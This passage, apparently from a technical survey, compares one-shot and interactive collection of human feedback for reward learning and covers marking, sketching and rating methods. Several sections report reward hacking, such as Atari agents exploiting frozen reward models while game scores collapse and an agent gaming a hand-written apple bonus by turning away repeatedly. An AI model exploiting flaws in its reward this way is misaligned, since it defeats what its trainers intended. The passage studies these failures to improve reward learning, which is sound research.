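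The one-shot agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that the mix of situations keeps changing during training, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward. Clips of an agent new to Pong probably contain many missed balls and very few winning shots, so a reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning much about how to win.

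This was a harsh version of one-shot collection, because clips from the start of training show an agent that acts almost at random. Labels on better or more varied behaviour might have worked. The Pong result shows that a few thousand correct answers can still leave out half of a simple game if they all concern the wrong stage of play.

### Reusing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested the fixed reward model under much more favourable conditions. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, with three runs of 50 million steps per game. A synthetic teacher provided labels interactively, 6,800 per game in the full schedule. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. From its first step, the new agent had a reward model that had learned from clips of every stage of a successful agent's training.

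Even so, the frozen model didn't produce significantly better results than interactive training in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, its results were much worse. The training curves for these three games, one run each, show predicted reward rising while the game score collapses, as in the six plates.

A reward model that had trained one agent well could fail with the next because it only had to be right about the behaviour that the first agent showed. The new agent learned along a different path and could find behaviour that the model overrated because no label had corrected it. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the learned rewards matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they think agents could exploit the imprecise timing. In the interactive runs, a behaviour that exploited such an error became common, so it appeared in the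 next clips and lost its reward once they were labelled.

The interactive agents' scores also sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the researchers added mistakes to the labels. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. That finding came from experiments with a synthetic teacher that always had access to the game's score. Human teachers can't correct behaviour that their own judgements reward. In Pong and Breakout, for instance, they gave hitting the ball priority over scoring, so an agent could sometimes be rewarded for dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart, despite continuing feedback.

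### The same choice with language models

Direct comparisons are more common for language models, where the teacher judges text instead of clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports one in which human labellers chose the best of four texts and the reward model learned from their choices. In the one-shot version, all the texts came from the original language model, while the interactive version also included texts from the model as it trained.

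The result depended on the task. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the interactively trained model 71% of the time, and the one-shot model often wrote inaccurate summaries. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about equally well either way, with splits of 50–50 and 52–48. Even 20,000 one-shot labels were barely better than 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data, since earlier work had shown language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. The 71% is less certain than it looks because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

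Later studies found that collecting feedback throughout training greatly reduced the amount needed, but the feedback came from programs rather than people. *LIONs* (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After training on 10,000 one-shot comparisons, one round with 10,000 comparisons of the model's own new responses gave results comparable to training on 100,000 one-shot comparisons. However, using 100,000 one-shot comparisons instead of 10,000 improved results only slightly in absolute terms, for example from 12.7 to 14.9 on one benchmark.

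The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with nine billion parameters on choices simulated by a much larger one. They compared four methods:

- The offline method collected all choices on responses from the original model.
- The periodic method switched to responses from the newest model after every 25,600 choices, and retrained from scratch each time.
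- The online method adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.
- The last method added a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to the online method, and used it to pick which responses to compare.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the reduction to reach a thousandfold at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation. Part of the tenfold reduction comes from choosing informative pairs, not from the timing of the labels. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

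Distribution shift should be a bigger problem for clips than for language models, which strengthens the case for interactive collection. A language model is already competent when preference training begins, and the training usually penalises it for moving far from its starting point. Its later responses therefore resemble its early ones much more than a trained robot's movements resemble an untrained robot's. The size of the savings seen with language models is unlikely to carry over to clips, because the teacher of a language model sees a complete response, while a clip shows a few seconds of a longer task. For agents that practise in games and simulations, the most direct evidence is still the synthetic-label tests of 2017 and 2018.

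### How often to ask

In their experiments with human teachers, Ibarz and colleagues had people label clips about every six hours. The agent took about 1.2 million steps between sessions, so a full run of 50 million steps takes about ten days and needs about forty labelling sessions.

Both Atari studies collected labels quickly at first and then more slowly. The full schedule of Ibarz and colleagues began with 500 labels before the main training. After *T* steps, the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

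5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000)

The labelling rate halves by step 5 million and falls to one eleventh of its initial value by step 50 million. Of the 6,300 labels collected during training, about 1,800 come in the first tenth of the run and about 250 in the last tenth. Half are collected by step 11.6 million. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all labels from an untrained policy, then lowered the rate in a similar way.

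The early labels matter because an agent trained with a bad reward model can pick up habits that it never unlearns. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on its first labels for a while before letting the agent learn from it. The later labels let the reward model adapt as the agent reaches new situations. Since these labels are few, the older ones could outweigh them, so the researchers trained the Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, nearly half were no longer used. Ibarz and colleagues kept all of their labels. The general shape of these schedules has a sensible rationale, but there is little evidence for the exact numbers because neither study reports testing its schedule against evenly spaced labels.

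Ziegler and colleagues used a formula that includes one-shot collection as a special case. Let *N*₀ be the number of labels collected before training, *N* the total, and *x* the fraction of training completed. The number of labels due by that point is

*N*₀ + (*N* − *N*₀)(1 − (1 − *x*)²)

Halfway through training, three quarters of the later labels are due. If the labellers fall behind, training pauses. Setting *N*₀, the number of labels due at the start, equal to *N*, the total, gives one-shot collection. Otherwise, a designer can choose how many labels to hold back and how often to refit the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues refitted theirs 19 times during training.

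More frequent updates keep the clips closer to the agent's current behaviour, but they leave less time to gather each batch of answers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "lazy" updates as a compromise. The algorithm delays changing its policy so that several people can answer queries in parallel.

### What one-shot collection offers

Labels are easier to organise if they are collected only once. Nobody has to be on call while the agent trains, and expensive computers don't sit idle when no labeller is available. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels beforehand greatly simplified training, and their released code supports only this approach. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the offline approach as preferred when annotators aren't readily available to give feedback in real time.

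When labels are collected only once, researchers can also check them before using them, fit several kinds of reward model to the same answers, and rerun an experiment without asking anyone again. Interactive labels can be reused in later projects too, but they concentrate on the faults of the agent that produced the clips. The frozen reward models in Atari show the risk of going further and training a new agent against an old reward model with nobody monitoring it.

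Fixed recordings can also be safer, because interactive collection can correct a mistake only after the agent has made it. This does no harm when a simulated robot drops plates, but a real robot would break them, and a system that recommends medical treatment can't try out bad treatments for a doctor to reject. In such settings, recordings of what people or earlier systems have done may be the only acceptable source of clips.

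### When a fixed dataset is enough

Theorists use the coverage coefficient *C* to measure how well the recordings cover a policy. For each combination of situation and action, they divide how often the policy would produce it by how often it occurs in the recordings, and *C* is the largest of these ratios. A lower *C* means better coverage. In the plate example, always carrying six plates has *C* = 100% / 1% = 100, while always carrying two has *C* = 100% / 39% ≈ 2.6.

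The early trips therefore cover the best policy well, even though the reward model led the robot away from it. An algorithm can avoid this mistake through *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst about anything the recordings rarely show. It would give six plates a low score for lack of evidence, so two plates would score higher. Online methods can use the opposite principle, *optimism*, because they can try an uncertain behaviour and ask the teacher about it. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how best to apply either principle to language models is still an open question.

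Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much data pessimism needs. They consider *n* recorded episodes of *H* steps each, with one label for each episode's total reward. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's policy falls short of the best one by at most

*H*² √(*C* / *n*)

where *C* is the coverage of the best policy. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Doubling the length of the episodes takes sixteen times as many for the same error. The dependence on *H*, *C* and *n* is similar when the teacher compares pairs of episodes instead of scoring them.

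Ren and Xie prove that, for scored episodes, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on the length and number of episodes. One of the two factors of *H* comes from giving each episode a single label instead of a reward at each step. A short clip has fewer steps per label, so this penalty should be smaller for clips, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The guarantee also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. It applies to a pessimistic algorithm, so it doesn't cover fitting a reward model once and letting the agent maximise it freely.

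Good coverage isn't always enough. Suppose an episode counts as a success only if every step goes right, so that breaking one glass makes the whole job a failure. Ren and Xie prove that, even with good coverage, learning such a task from success-or-failure labels can take on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is about a million episodes. As with APRIL's verdicts on whole rollouts, the label doesn't show what caused the failure.

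Kang reaches a more encouraging conclusion for a simpler problem, in which the system gives a single response and all that matters is whether the reward model ranks the best response first. The expected loss then shrinks exponentially with the number of one-shot comparisons, so cutting it from a tenth to a thousandth takes only about three times as many comparisons. The result assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, that the best response beats the others by a clear margin, and that the policy stays within what the reference model already produces.

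A language model can come close to meeting the last condition because it already gives good answers some of the time, but an agent that starts from scratch can't in practice. If a trick takes 20 correct choices in a row, and the agent picks at random from four actions each time, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. No set of recordings of a practical size would show the teacher the trick. Interactive collection solves this problem by letting the teacher reward partial progress until the full behaviour begins to appear.

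### Ten labels on existing recordings

Recordings of competent behaviour can also fill it. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,000 unlabelled recordings of a simulated robot arm for each task. In 50 of them, a hand-written program did the task with some noise added to its movements. In the other 950, the arm made random movements 80% of the time.

For each task, the software chose ten pairs of 50-step clips from a fixed set of recordings, one pair at a time, for a synthetic teacher to compare. It updated its reward models after each answer, so earlier answers influenced which pairs it chose next. It looked for pairs whose answers would reveal most about the best policy, without trying to get the reward right everywhere. Afterwards it used the learned reward to score all the recordings and trained a policy on them by offline reinforcement learning. This training was pessimistic,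 lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 where the software's estimates were most uncertain, so that future rewards counted for less there.

Across ten tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on a normalised scale. The next best method averaged 57.0 with the same number of labels, and three others averaged between 25 and 31. More labels helped up to a point. On a task that involved using a hammer, the score rose from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, but only to 80 with 100. This may be because, in the paper's theory, parts of the bound on the error shrink with more recordings but not with more labels. One of those parts arises only because every query has to use existing recordings.

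OPRIDE's good results come partly from the recordings. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to recorded behaviour even if the reward is useless, so Yang and colleagues also trained agents with every reward set to zero. On a pushing task, these agents scored 57.5, almost as much as the 59.1 OPRIDE scored with its learned reward, but on a sweeping task the learned reward raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5. A good result from ten labels can therefore mean either that the labels were informative or that the task hardly needed them, and a zero-reward test helps distinguish the two.

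Yang and colleagues also tested human teachers. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game for five Atari games, and OPRIDE beat four other offline methods on all five. Since none of those methods collected new clips, the experiment shows how to get more from a fixed dataset. It didn't test whether the same people could have taught more by watching an agent learn.

### Carrying old judgements over to new behaviour

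A hybrid method can start with human labels collected only once and keep updating the reward model on the agent's current behaviour. In *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people gave 100 comparisons for each of a few robot tasks, and the robot then learned a related task with no further human feedback.

The software first learns a reward model from the old tasks. It also learns to describe how two clips differ in terms that depend as little as possible on the task. As the robot trains on the new task, the software takes pairs of clips from its latest rollouts, matches them to labelled pairs with similar differences, and copies the labels across. For example, it matched a pair from a sweeping task to a pair from a window-closing task because the better clip in each pair showed a more efficient approach to the object. The software gives doubtful matches less weight, and early batches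 consist mostly of pairs that resemble the old ones. It then continues training the reward model on the copied labels.

In simulation, this worked about as well as training on a synthetic teacher's labels for the new task, and sometimes better. Wang and colleagues then moved the simulation-trained policies to a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put objects into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier transfer method succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10, respectively. Ten attempts per task are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the gap between the methods is large.

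PrefO2O updates its reward model on current clips, as interactive collection does, but its labels are based on human judgements from earlier tasks. If the table-clearing robot began to sweep cutlery onto the floor, and nothing had ever fallen in the earlier tasks, none of the old labels would clearly show that this was bad, and no person would see the new clips. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer remains an open challenge when people's preferences depend on kinds of behaviour absent from the earlier tasks.

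## Marking and scoring moments within one clip

A teacher can only compare two clips if they are similar enough. This is easy when both show the same robot hopping, but harder when one shows the table-clearing robot stacking plates and the other shows it looking for a dropped spoon. Researchers have therefore developed ways for a teacher to judge one recording at a time. The teacher can divide it into good and bad stretches, mark moments in it, draw a curve of the agent's progress, or rate the whole recording.

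### Why long recordings are hard to compare

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team ran into this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated house where a person gives an agent instructions and asks it questions in ordinary language. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team says that comparing two of these episodes is like comparing apples with oranges, because each has its own setting, conversation and tasks. Wilson and colleagues had made clips comparable by starting both from the same state, but long interactions diverge even from an identical start. The problem doesn't arise with language models, which can answer exactly the same prompt twice.

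A long recording also tends to mix good and bad behaviour, which a single judgement of the whole recording hides. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robot rollouts that contain competent work, repeated failed attempts and useful recoveries in one episode. A robot that imitates the whole episode learns avoidable mistakes, but throwing the episode away wastes the recoveries. The HELP software automatically cuts rollouts into pieces and keeps the useful ones. In tests on real robots, adding these pieces to human corrections improved the success rate by 1.5 to 3 times as much as the corrections alone did.

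### Cutting a recording into good and bad stretches

In Active Reward Learning from Critiques (ARC; Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot proposes a short run, and the teacher cuts it into pieces and labels each one good or bad. Two cuts in an eight-step run give the software eight labels, one for each action. The teacher doesn't have to be present or know how to control the robot, so Cui and Niekum suggest that a robot that runs into an error at work could send its run to a remote call centre.

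A "good" label means that the action was one of the best available in that situation, and a "bad" label means that a better one existed. The software considers many candidate reward functions and works out how well each one explains the labels. For a given candidate, let Q(*s*, *a*) be the return the robot would get by taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

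P(good) = exp(αQ(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(αQ(*s*, *b*))

P(bad) = 1 − P(good)

where the sum covers every available action *b*, and α sets how much the software trusts the labels. Multiplying these probabilities over all the labelled actions gives the likelihood of the candidate.

For example, suppose the table-clearing robot is holding a full glass and can carry it upright, tilt it or let go. One candidate reward gives these actions Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. With α = 1, their probabilities of being good are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the teacher labels carrying the glass upright as good and letting go as bad, the likelihood of those labels is 0.67 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.61. Under a candidate with the values reversed, it is 0.09 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.03. The labels are therefore about 20 times as likely under the sensible reward.

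The formula handles ties badly. The probabilities of the available actions add up to 1, so two equally good actions can each get at most one half, even though the teacher should call both good.

The software finds plausible reward functions by trial and error. It changes a reward function slightly, works out the best policy for the new version, and compares how likely the labels are under each version. It always keeps a change that makes the labels more likely, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. This produces a sample of reward functions that fit the labels given so far.

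ARC then uses this sample to choose the next run. For each action, it estimates how much a "good" or a "bad" label would change the sample, and weights each change by how likely that label is. Without the weighting, it would favour actions where only a very unlikely label would be informative. It adds up these expected changes over the run, giving less weight to later steps because their estimates depend on guesses about earlier labels. The candidate runs come from policies that are optimal for one of the sampled rewards, because a run built from the most informative actions could make the robot move back and forth, which people would find hard to judge.

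Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8 × 8 grids and on a simulated task of placing an object on a table, using a program that knew the best policy as the teacher. They compared ARC with random runs and with an older method that asks for demonstrations of single actions in the most uncertain situations.

On the most complex grids, ARC learned much faster per round than random runs but slower than the demonstration method, though it gradually caught up. The demonstration method's lead makes sense because a demonstration shows the best action, while a "bad" label rules out only one action. When Cui and Niekum measured learning per label, ARC did best because each of its eight-step runs needed only two or three labelled segments.

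The result per label depends on counting one cut as as much work as one demonstrated action. To place a cut, however, a person has to watch the run and decide where it went wrong. No people took part in the experiments, though Cui and Niekum planned a user study. They did test mistaken labels, and found that a lower α improved the results when 40% of the labels were noisy. ARC is also slow to compute, because every small change to a candidate reward means solving the task again. This is manageable on a grid of 64 squares but not for a robot that learns from video.

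### Marking progress and mistakes

The Interactive Agents Team had raters watch recorded Playhouse episodes, moving back and forth through the video, and click wherever the agent got closer to completing its instruction or further from it. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the guidelines suggested positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else or knocking objects over earned a negative mark. Raters also marked each of the agent's spoken replies as right or wrong.

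Human raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Some episodes showed people doing the tasks, and in others a person took over from the agent when it failed. Most episodes had only one rater.

The team's method, *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry* modelling, turns each mark into a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A neural network produces a utility, U, for everything that has happened up to a given moment. For two moments *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *t*₂ later, the loss depends on the marks between them:

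| Marks between the moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U(*t*₂) − U(*t*₁)) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U(*t*₁) − U(*t*₂)) |
| None | *C* × (U(*t*₂) − U(*t*₁))² |
| Both kinds | None, since the software skips the pair |

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the Bradley–Terry formula for a difference of *x*. The constant *C* sets how strongly the software keeps the utility flat when nothing notable happens.

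Suppose the table-clearing robot picks up a dirty glass at 5 seconds and puts it in the dishwasher at 12 seconds, and the rater marks both moments as progress. At 20 seconds the robot knocks a fork onto the floor, and the rater adds a negative mark. The network currently gives utilities of 0 at the start, 1.0 at 8 seconds, 1.5 at 15 seconds and 0.5 at 25 seconds.

| Moments | Marks between them | Better moment | Predicted probability | Loss |
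|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 8 s | + | 8 s | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 s and 15 s | + + | 15 s | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| 8 s and 15 s | + | 15 s | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| 15 s and 25 s | − | 15 s | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 s and 25 s | + + − | unknown | – | – |
| 8 s and 25 s | + − | unknown | – | – |

Three marks produce four comparisons, and using every moment of the video would produce many more. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(*t* + 1) − U(*t*). In this example, the robot earns 1.0 by 8 seconds and another 0.5 by 15 seconds, then loses 1.0 by 25 seconds.

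The marks don't show whether the robot ended up better off than it started. The network's values for the separate steps add up to a gain of 0.5, but the sizes of those values come from the network, since the rater marked only whether each step made things better or worse. A broken glass would have received the same single negative mark as the dropped fork.

The team also tried a more direct approach, in which the network predicted where a rater would click and the agent received those predicted clicks as rewards. These agents beat imitation but did significantly worse than those trained on utilities. Treating marks as comparisons therefore seems to help, at least with this amount of data.

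### From marks to a better agent

The agent learned to imitate people before it received any rewards. Practising with live people would have been too slow, so the team used recorded episodes. The simulator recreated the original room and replayed the person's instructions, while the agent acted freely. This gave the agent realistic requests, but the recorded person couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes.

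People then tested the agent by interacting with it in five-minute sessions, giving an average of 3.5 instructions or questions and judging the result of each. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the success rate of people in the same role. It did better than agents trained only by imitation, and finished sooner. The improvement was much larger for movement tasks than for answering questions.

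The team trained other agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up, which shows why human marks were worth collecting.

The team didn't train an agent on comparisons between episodes, so none of this shows that marks teach better than comparisons. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Event2Reward*. Their model estimates how far a robot has got with its task. It learns the overall scale from successful recordings, in which the researchers assume that progress rises steadily. It then learns from stalls, setbacks and recoveries in less tidy recordings. For instance, if a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, progress should be lower after the drop than before it or after the recovery, but nobody has to say by how much.

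On four simulated tasks, adding these relations within a recording improved robot learning more than adding preferences between whole recordings did. All the versions started from the same model, so the difference is good evidence for local labels on this kind of task. For the main dataset, people and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated each recording independently. On one collection of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main category 87.56% of the time.

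### Building towers in two rounds

The Interactive Agents Team also tested whether marking a better agent's behaviour would improve it further. People asked the imitation-trained agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, choosing the objects and locations themselves. Raters marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the marks and a new agent on the model's rewards. People then gave the new agent similar requests in another 66,000 episodes. The team added these episodes to the old data, updated the reward model and trained a second agent.

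Each round produced a better agent, and the second round's agent scored higher than people on a set of tower-building scenarios that human raters judged. Feedback collection was interactive but infrequent, since each agent trained against a fixed reward model and new marks arrived only between rounds. The team's explanation for needing a second round amounts to distribution shift.

The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, because the second reward model also had more than twice as much data. A fairer test would have collected the extra 66,000 episodes from the original agent and compared the results. The experiment also covered only one type of task, although people's requests varied within it.

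### Drawing a curve of progress

A teacher can give more detail by drawing a curve of how well the task is going at every moment. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, call this *reward sketching*. The teacher moves the mouse across the screen to play the video, and the cursor's height gives each frame a value between 0 and 1. Values in the green zone at the top mean the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

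People largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but not about how high to draw the curve. So the reward model is trained to rank moments within a sketch rather than match their exact heights. If one moment is drawn more than 0.2 higher than another, the loss penalises the model unless it scores that moment at least 0.1 higher. Suppose a teacher draws 0.2 when the robot touches a block and 0.5 when it grips the block, and the model predicts 0.40 and 0.45. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.05.

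A second part of the loss separates success from everything else. Moments drawn above 0.85 should get a predicted reward of at least 0.9, and those drawn below 0.85 should get at most 0.7. This part has ten times the weight, and it gives the model a standard of success that holds across episodes.

Cabi and colleagues used the finished model to score their whole archive of robot recordings, including attempts at other tasks, then trained new policies on the scored recordings by offline reinforcement learning. People drew 894 sketches for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. With familiar blocks, the robot succeeded in 80% of lifts and 60% of stacks, from ten starting positions. With green blocks it had never seen, these rates were 50% and 40%. It lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts.

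The first sketches weren't enough, because early reward models often gave high scores to the wrong behaviour, which the researchers call "delusions". A person then sketched some of the episodes where this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. They usually repeated this two or three times per task. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

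They also tried a faster cycle to teach a robot to insert a USB key. The cycle began with 100 sketched human demonstrations, and a person added about 65 more sketches while the robot practised. Over three repetitions, the robot averaged a success rate above 80% within eight hours.

Sketching suits tasks in which a person can tell how close the robot is to finishing. Cabi and colleagues warn that it would be hard to sketch a curve for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters. When a robot clears a table, the curve could rise as it removes the dishes, but it would be hard to sketch how gracefully it carries them.

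### Sketches of imagined clips

In the USB and stacking tasks, the robot had to make a mistake before anyone could sketch it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* by having people sketch simulated clips. Contractors first explored a 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The researchers used these recordings to train a neural network to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. They then used the network as a simulator to generate 50-step clips, some of which showed the agent going too near the edge.

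The agent's task was to eat three apples. Contractors raised the curve as the agent approached an apple, set it to zero when no apple was in view, and drew it at the lowest possible value when the agent was near the edge. After they had drawn 500 curves for random clips, the software generated clips that the reward model scored very high or very low, and contractors drew curves for 200 of these. This exposed some of the reward model's errors before an agent could exploit them.

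The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. It also fell far less often during training than a conventional learner, which fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The only falls in the new method's training were the contractors' mistakes while exploring.

Sketches worked much better than simpler labels. When people labelled moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, with "good" reserved for eating an apple, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. The sketches also rewarded approaching an apple, which happened far more often.

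Rahtz and colleagues estimate that each sketch took about 90 seconds, although their total of 10 hours for 700 sketches suggests a little under a minute. Each clip covered less than a second of the agent's behaviour. Annotation was therefore much slower than the hundreds of frames a minute that Cabi and colleagues report, perhaps because Rahtz's contractors had to judge exact distances in blurry video and could redraw the curve until it looked right.

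The sketches also measured closeness to an apple, so an agent could earn the most reward by standing next to one and never eating it. Using the change in the curve as the reward, as in the Playhouse, would have made this worse, because the contractors drew zero once an apple had disappeared. Eating an apple would then have earned a large negative reward.

The researchers instead added a hand-written bonus that the agent received when its predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, since this usually meant the agent had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Rahtz and colleagues conclude that sketches are hard to use for tasks with several stages, because either each stage needs its own curve or the teacher has to remember everything the agent has already done.

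### Rating the clip as a whole

A rating takes less work than a sketch but doesn't show which moments were good. White and colleagues fitted rewards to ratings by giving each category its own range of predicted returns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* argues that this pushes all the clips in a category towards the same return, even if some "good" clips are much better than others. Its method, R4, uses only the order of the categories.

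R4 takes one clip from each category, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. Suppose the teacher gave three clips ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared error:

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 ≈ 0.67

Ordinary ranks would make this loss impossible to train on directly, because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves the ranks the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the predicted returns. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

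If the ratings contain no mistakes and the model can represent the teacher's reward, the loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that put the categories in the right order. If some ratings are mistaken, the model learns each clip's average rating, and the order is still right as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

Because only the order matters, the teacher can add or merge categories during training. This helps early on, when all the clips may be poor and a single "bad" category would hide the differences between them. In one simulated walking task, the synthetic teacher began with eight categories for clips with returns below 100, and later merged them into three. R4 learned significantly faster than all four rival methods on three of six simulated tasks, and reached higher final returns than all of them on four. Three of the rivals compared clips in pairs, so R4 did at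 least as well as they did with half as many clips.

R4's eight human participants rated fixed sets of clips. Each person chose how many rating categories to use, which ranged from 4 to 12, and could skip a clip or extend the scale if they saw something worse than their lowest rating. The clips lasted 50 steps for a robot arm reaching a target and up to 200 for a hopping robot, because shorter hopping clips were too hard to judge. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and task.

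Using the same ratings, R4 produced better agents than White and colleagues' method. The average final return was −27.7 compared with −44.6 for the arm, and 1,410 compared with 724 for the hopping robot. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three didn't take the survey. None of the participants had another kind of feedback to compare this one with. The study doesn't show how well people would adapt their categories as an agent improved, because nobody rated clips from an agent that was learning from their answers.

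### Whether local marks make agents short-sighted

The Interactive Agents Team acknowledges that raters using its method may mark what looks like progress at the time and miss its long-term effects, and that the software treats every mark as equally important. Suppose the table-clearing robot can reach a dirty plate only by taking three clean bowls out of the dishwasher. If raters keep marking that step as a mistake, the robot may learn to leave the plate where it is.

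The way the method calculates rewards doesn't cause this by itself. When the reward is a change in utility, the gains and losses along the way cancel:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

If removing the bowls lowers utility by 1 and dealing with the plate then raises it by 3, the whole detour raises utility by 2. *ProCredit* (2026) uses the same calculation to reward software agents that work through a task in several turns, and notes that the total depends only on progress at the start and the end. An agent that adds up these rewards has a reason to accept a temporary loss.

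Discounting weakens that reason. The Playhouse agent used a discount factor of 0.96, which halves the value of a reward about every 17 steps. At that rate, losing 1 now to gain 3 later is worthwhile only if the gain comes within 26 steps. For a longer detour, the agent does better by doing nothing, even if the utilities are exactly right.

Nie and colleagues avoid this by using progress as a supplement to a separate reward for completing the task. If *p* is the predicted progress, the supplement at each step is

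γ*p*(*t* + 1) − *p*(*t*)

They set *p* to zero when the task ends. The discounted supplements then add up to −*p*(0) for every policy, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with the supplement and 23.3% with the completion reward alone. But this approach needs a way to recognise success, which the Playhouse agent didn't have for requests that people made up as they went.

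The objection is stronger when there is no separate success signal. In the bowl example, the rater might mark removing the bowls negatively and dealing with the plate positively. Because these marks have different signs, the software doesn't compare the moment before the detour with the moment after it. It has to estimate the overall effect from two marks of equal weight, which may make the detour look worthless.

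Asking the teacher the right question can prevent this. In ARC, a good action is the best one available given everything that follows, so a teacher who understands the task should label removing the bowls as good. This is easier with a recording than with live feedback, since the teacher can see how the detour ends before labelling its start. Under the Playhouse guidelines, teachers instead judged whether the agent had come closer to completing its instruction, which is easier to answer but more likely to penalise a detour.

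The Playhouse results suggest that short-sightedness wasn't a serious problem for short tasks. Building a tower takes several steps, and the agent became better at it than people. But the live test averaged 3.5 requests in five minutes, or less than 90 seconds per task, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that take an hour, where the benefit of a detour may come much later.

Newer labelling schemes for longer robot tasks record what each step has achieved. In *Grana* (2026), annotators mark where each subtask begins and ends, and any stretches where the robot performs poorly or loses progress. If a robot building a model aeroplane drops a screw during the seventh of nine subtasks, it loses its progress on that subtask but keeps credit for the first six. In *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026), a later mistake can also remove credit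 for earlier work. If the robot knocks over something it had already put in place, it loses the credit for placing it but can earn new credit by putting it back.

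## Giving reasons, advice and corrections

A mark on a recording shows when things got better or worse, but not the teacher's reason. A choice between two clips leaves out even more. Suppose the teacher prefers a clip in which the table-clearing robot carries two plates slowly to one in which it carries six plates fast. The teacher may object to the height of the stack or to the speed, and the label is the same either way. The label also doesn't show what would be better still, such as carrying three plates slowly or using a tray.

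More comparisons can reveal the teacher's reason if the clips vary the load and the speed separately. If the robot always rushes when it carries a tall stack, more comparisons can't separate the two, and the reward model may learn to penalise speed when the teacher only objected to the stack. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses it by adding a written reason in ordinary language to each choice.

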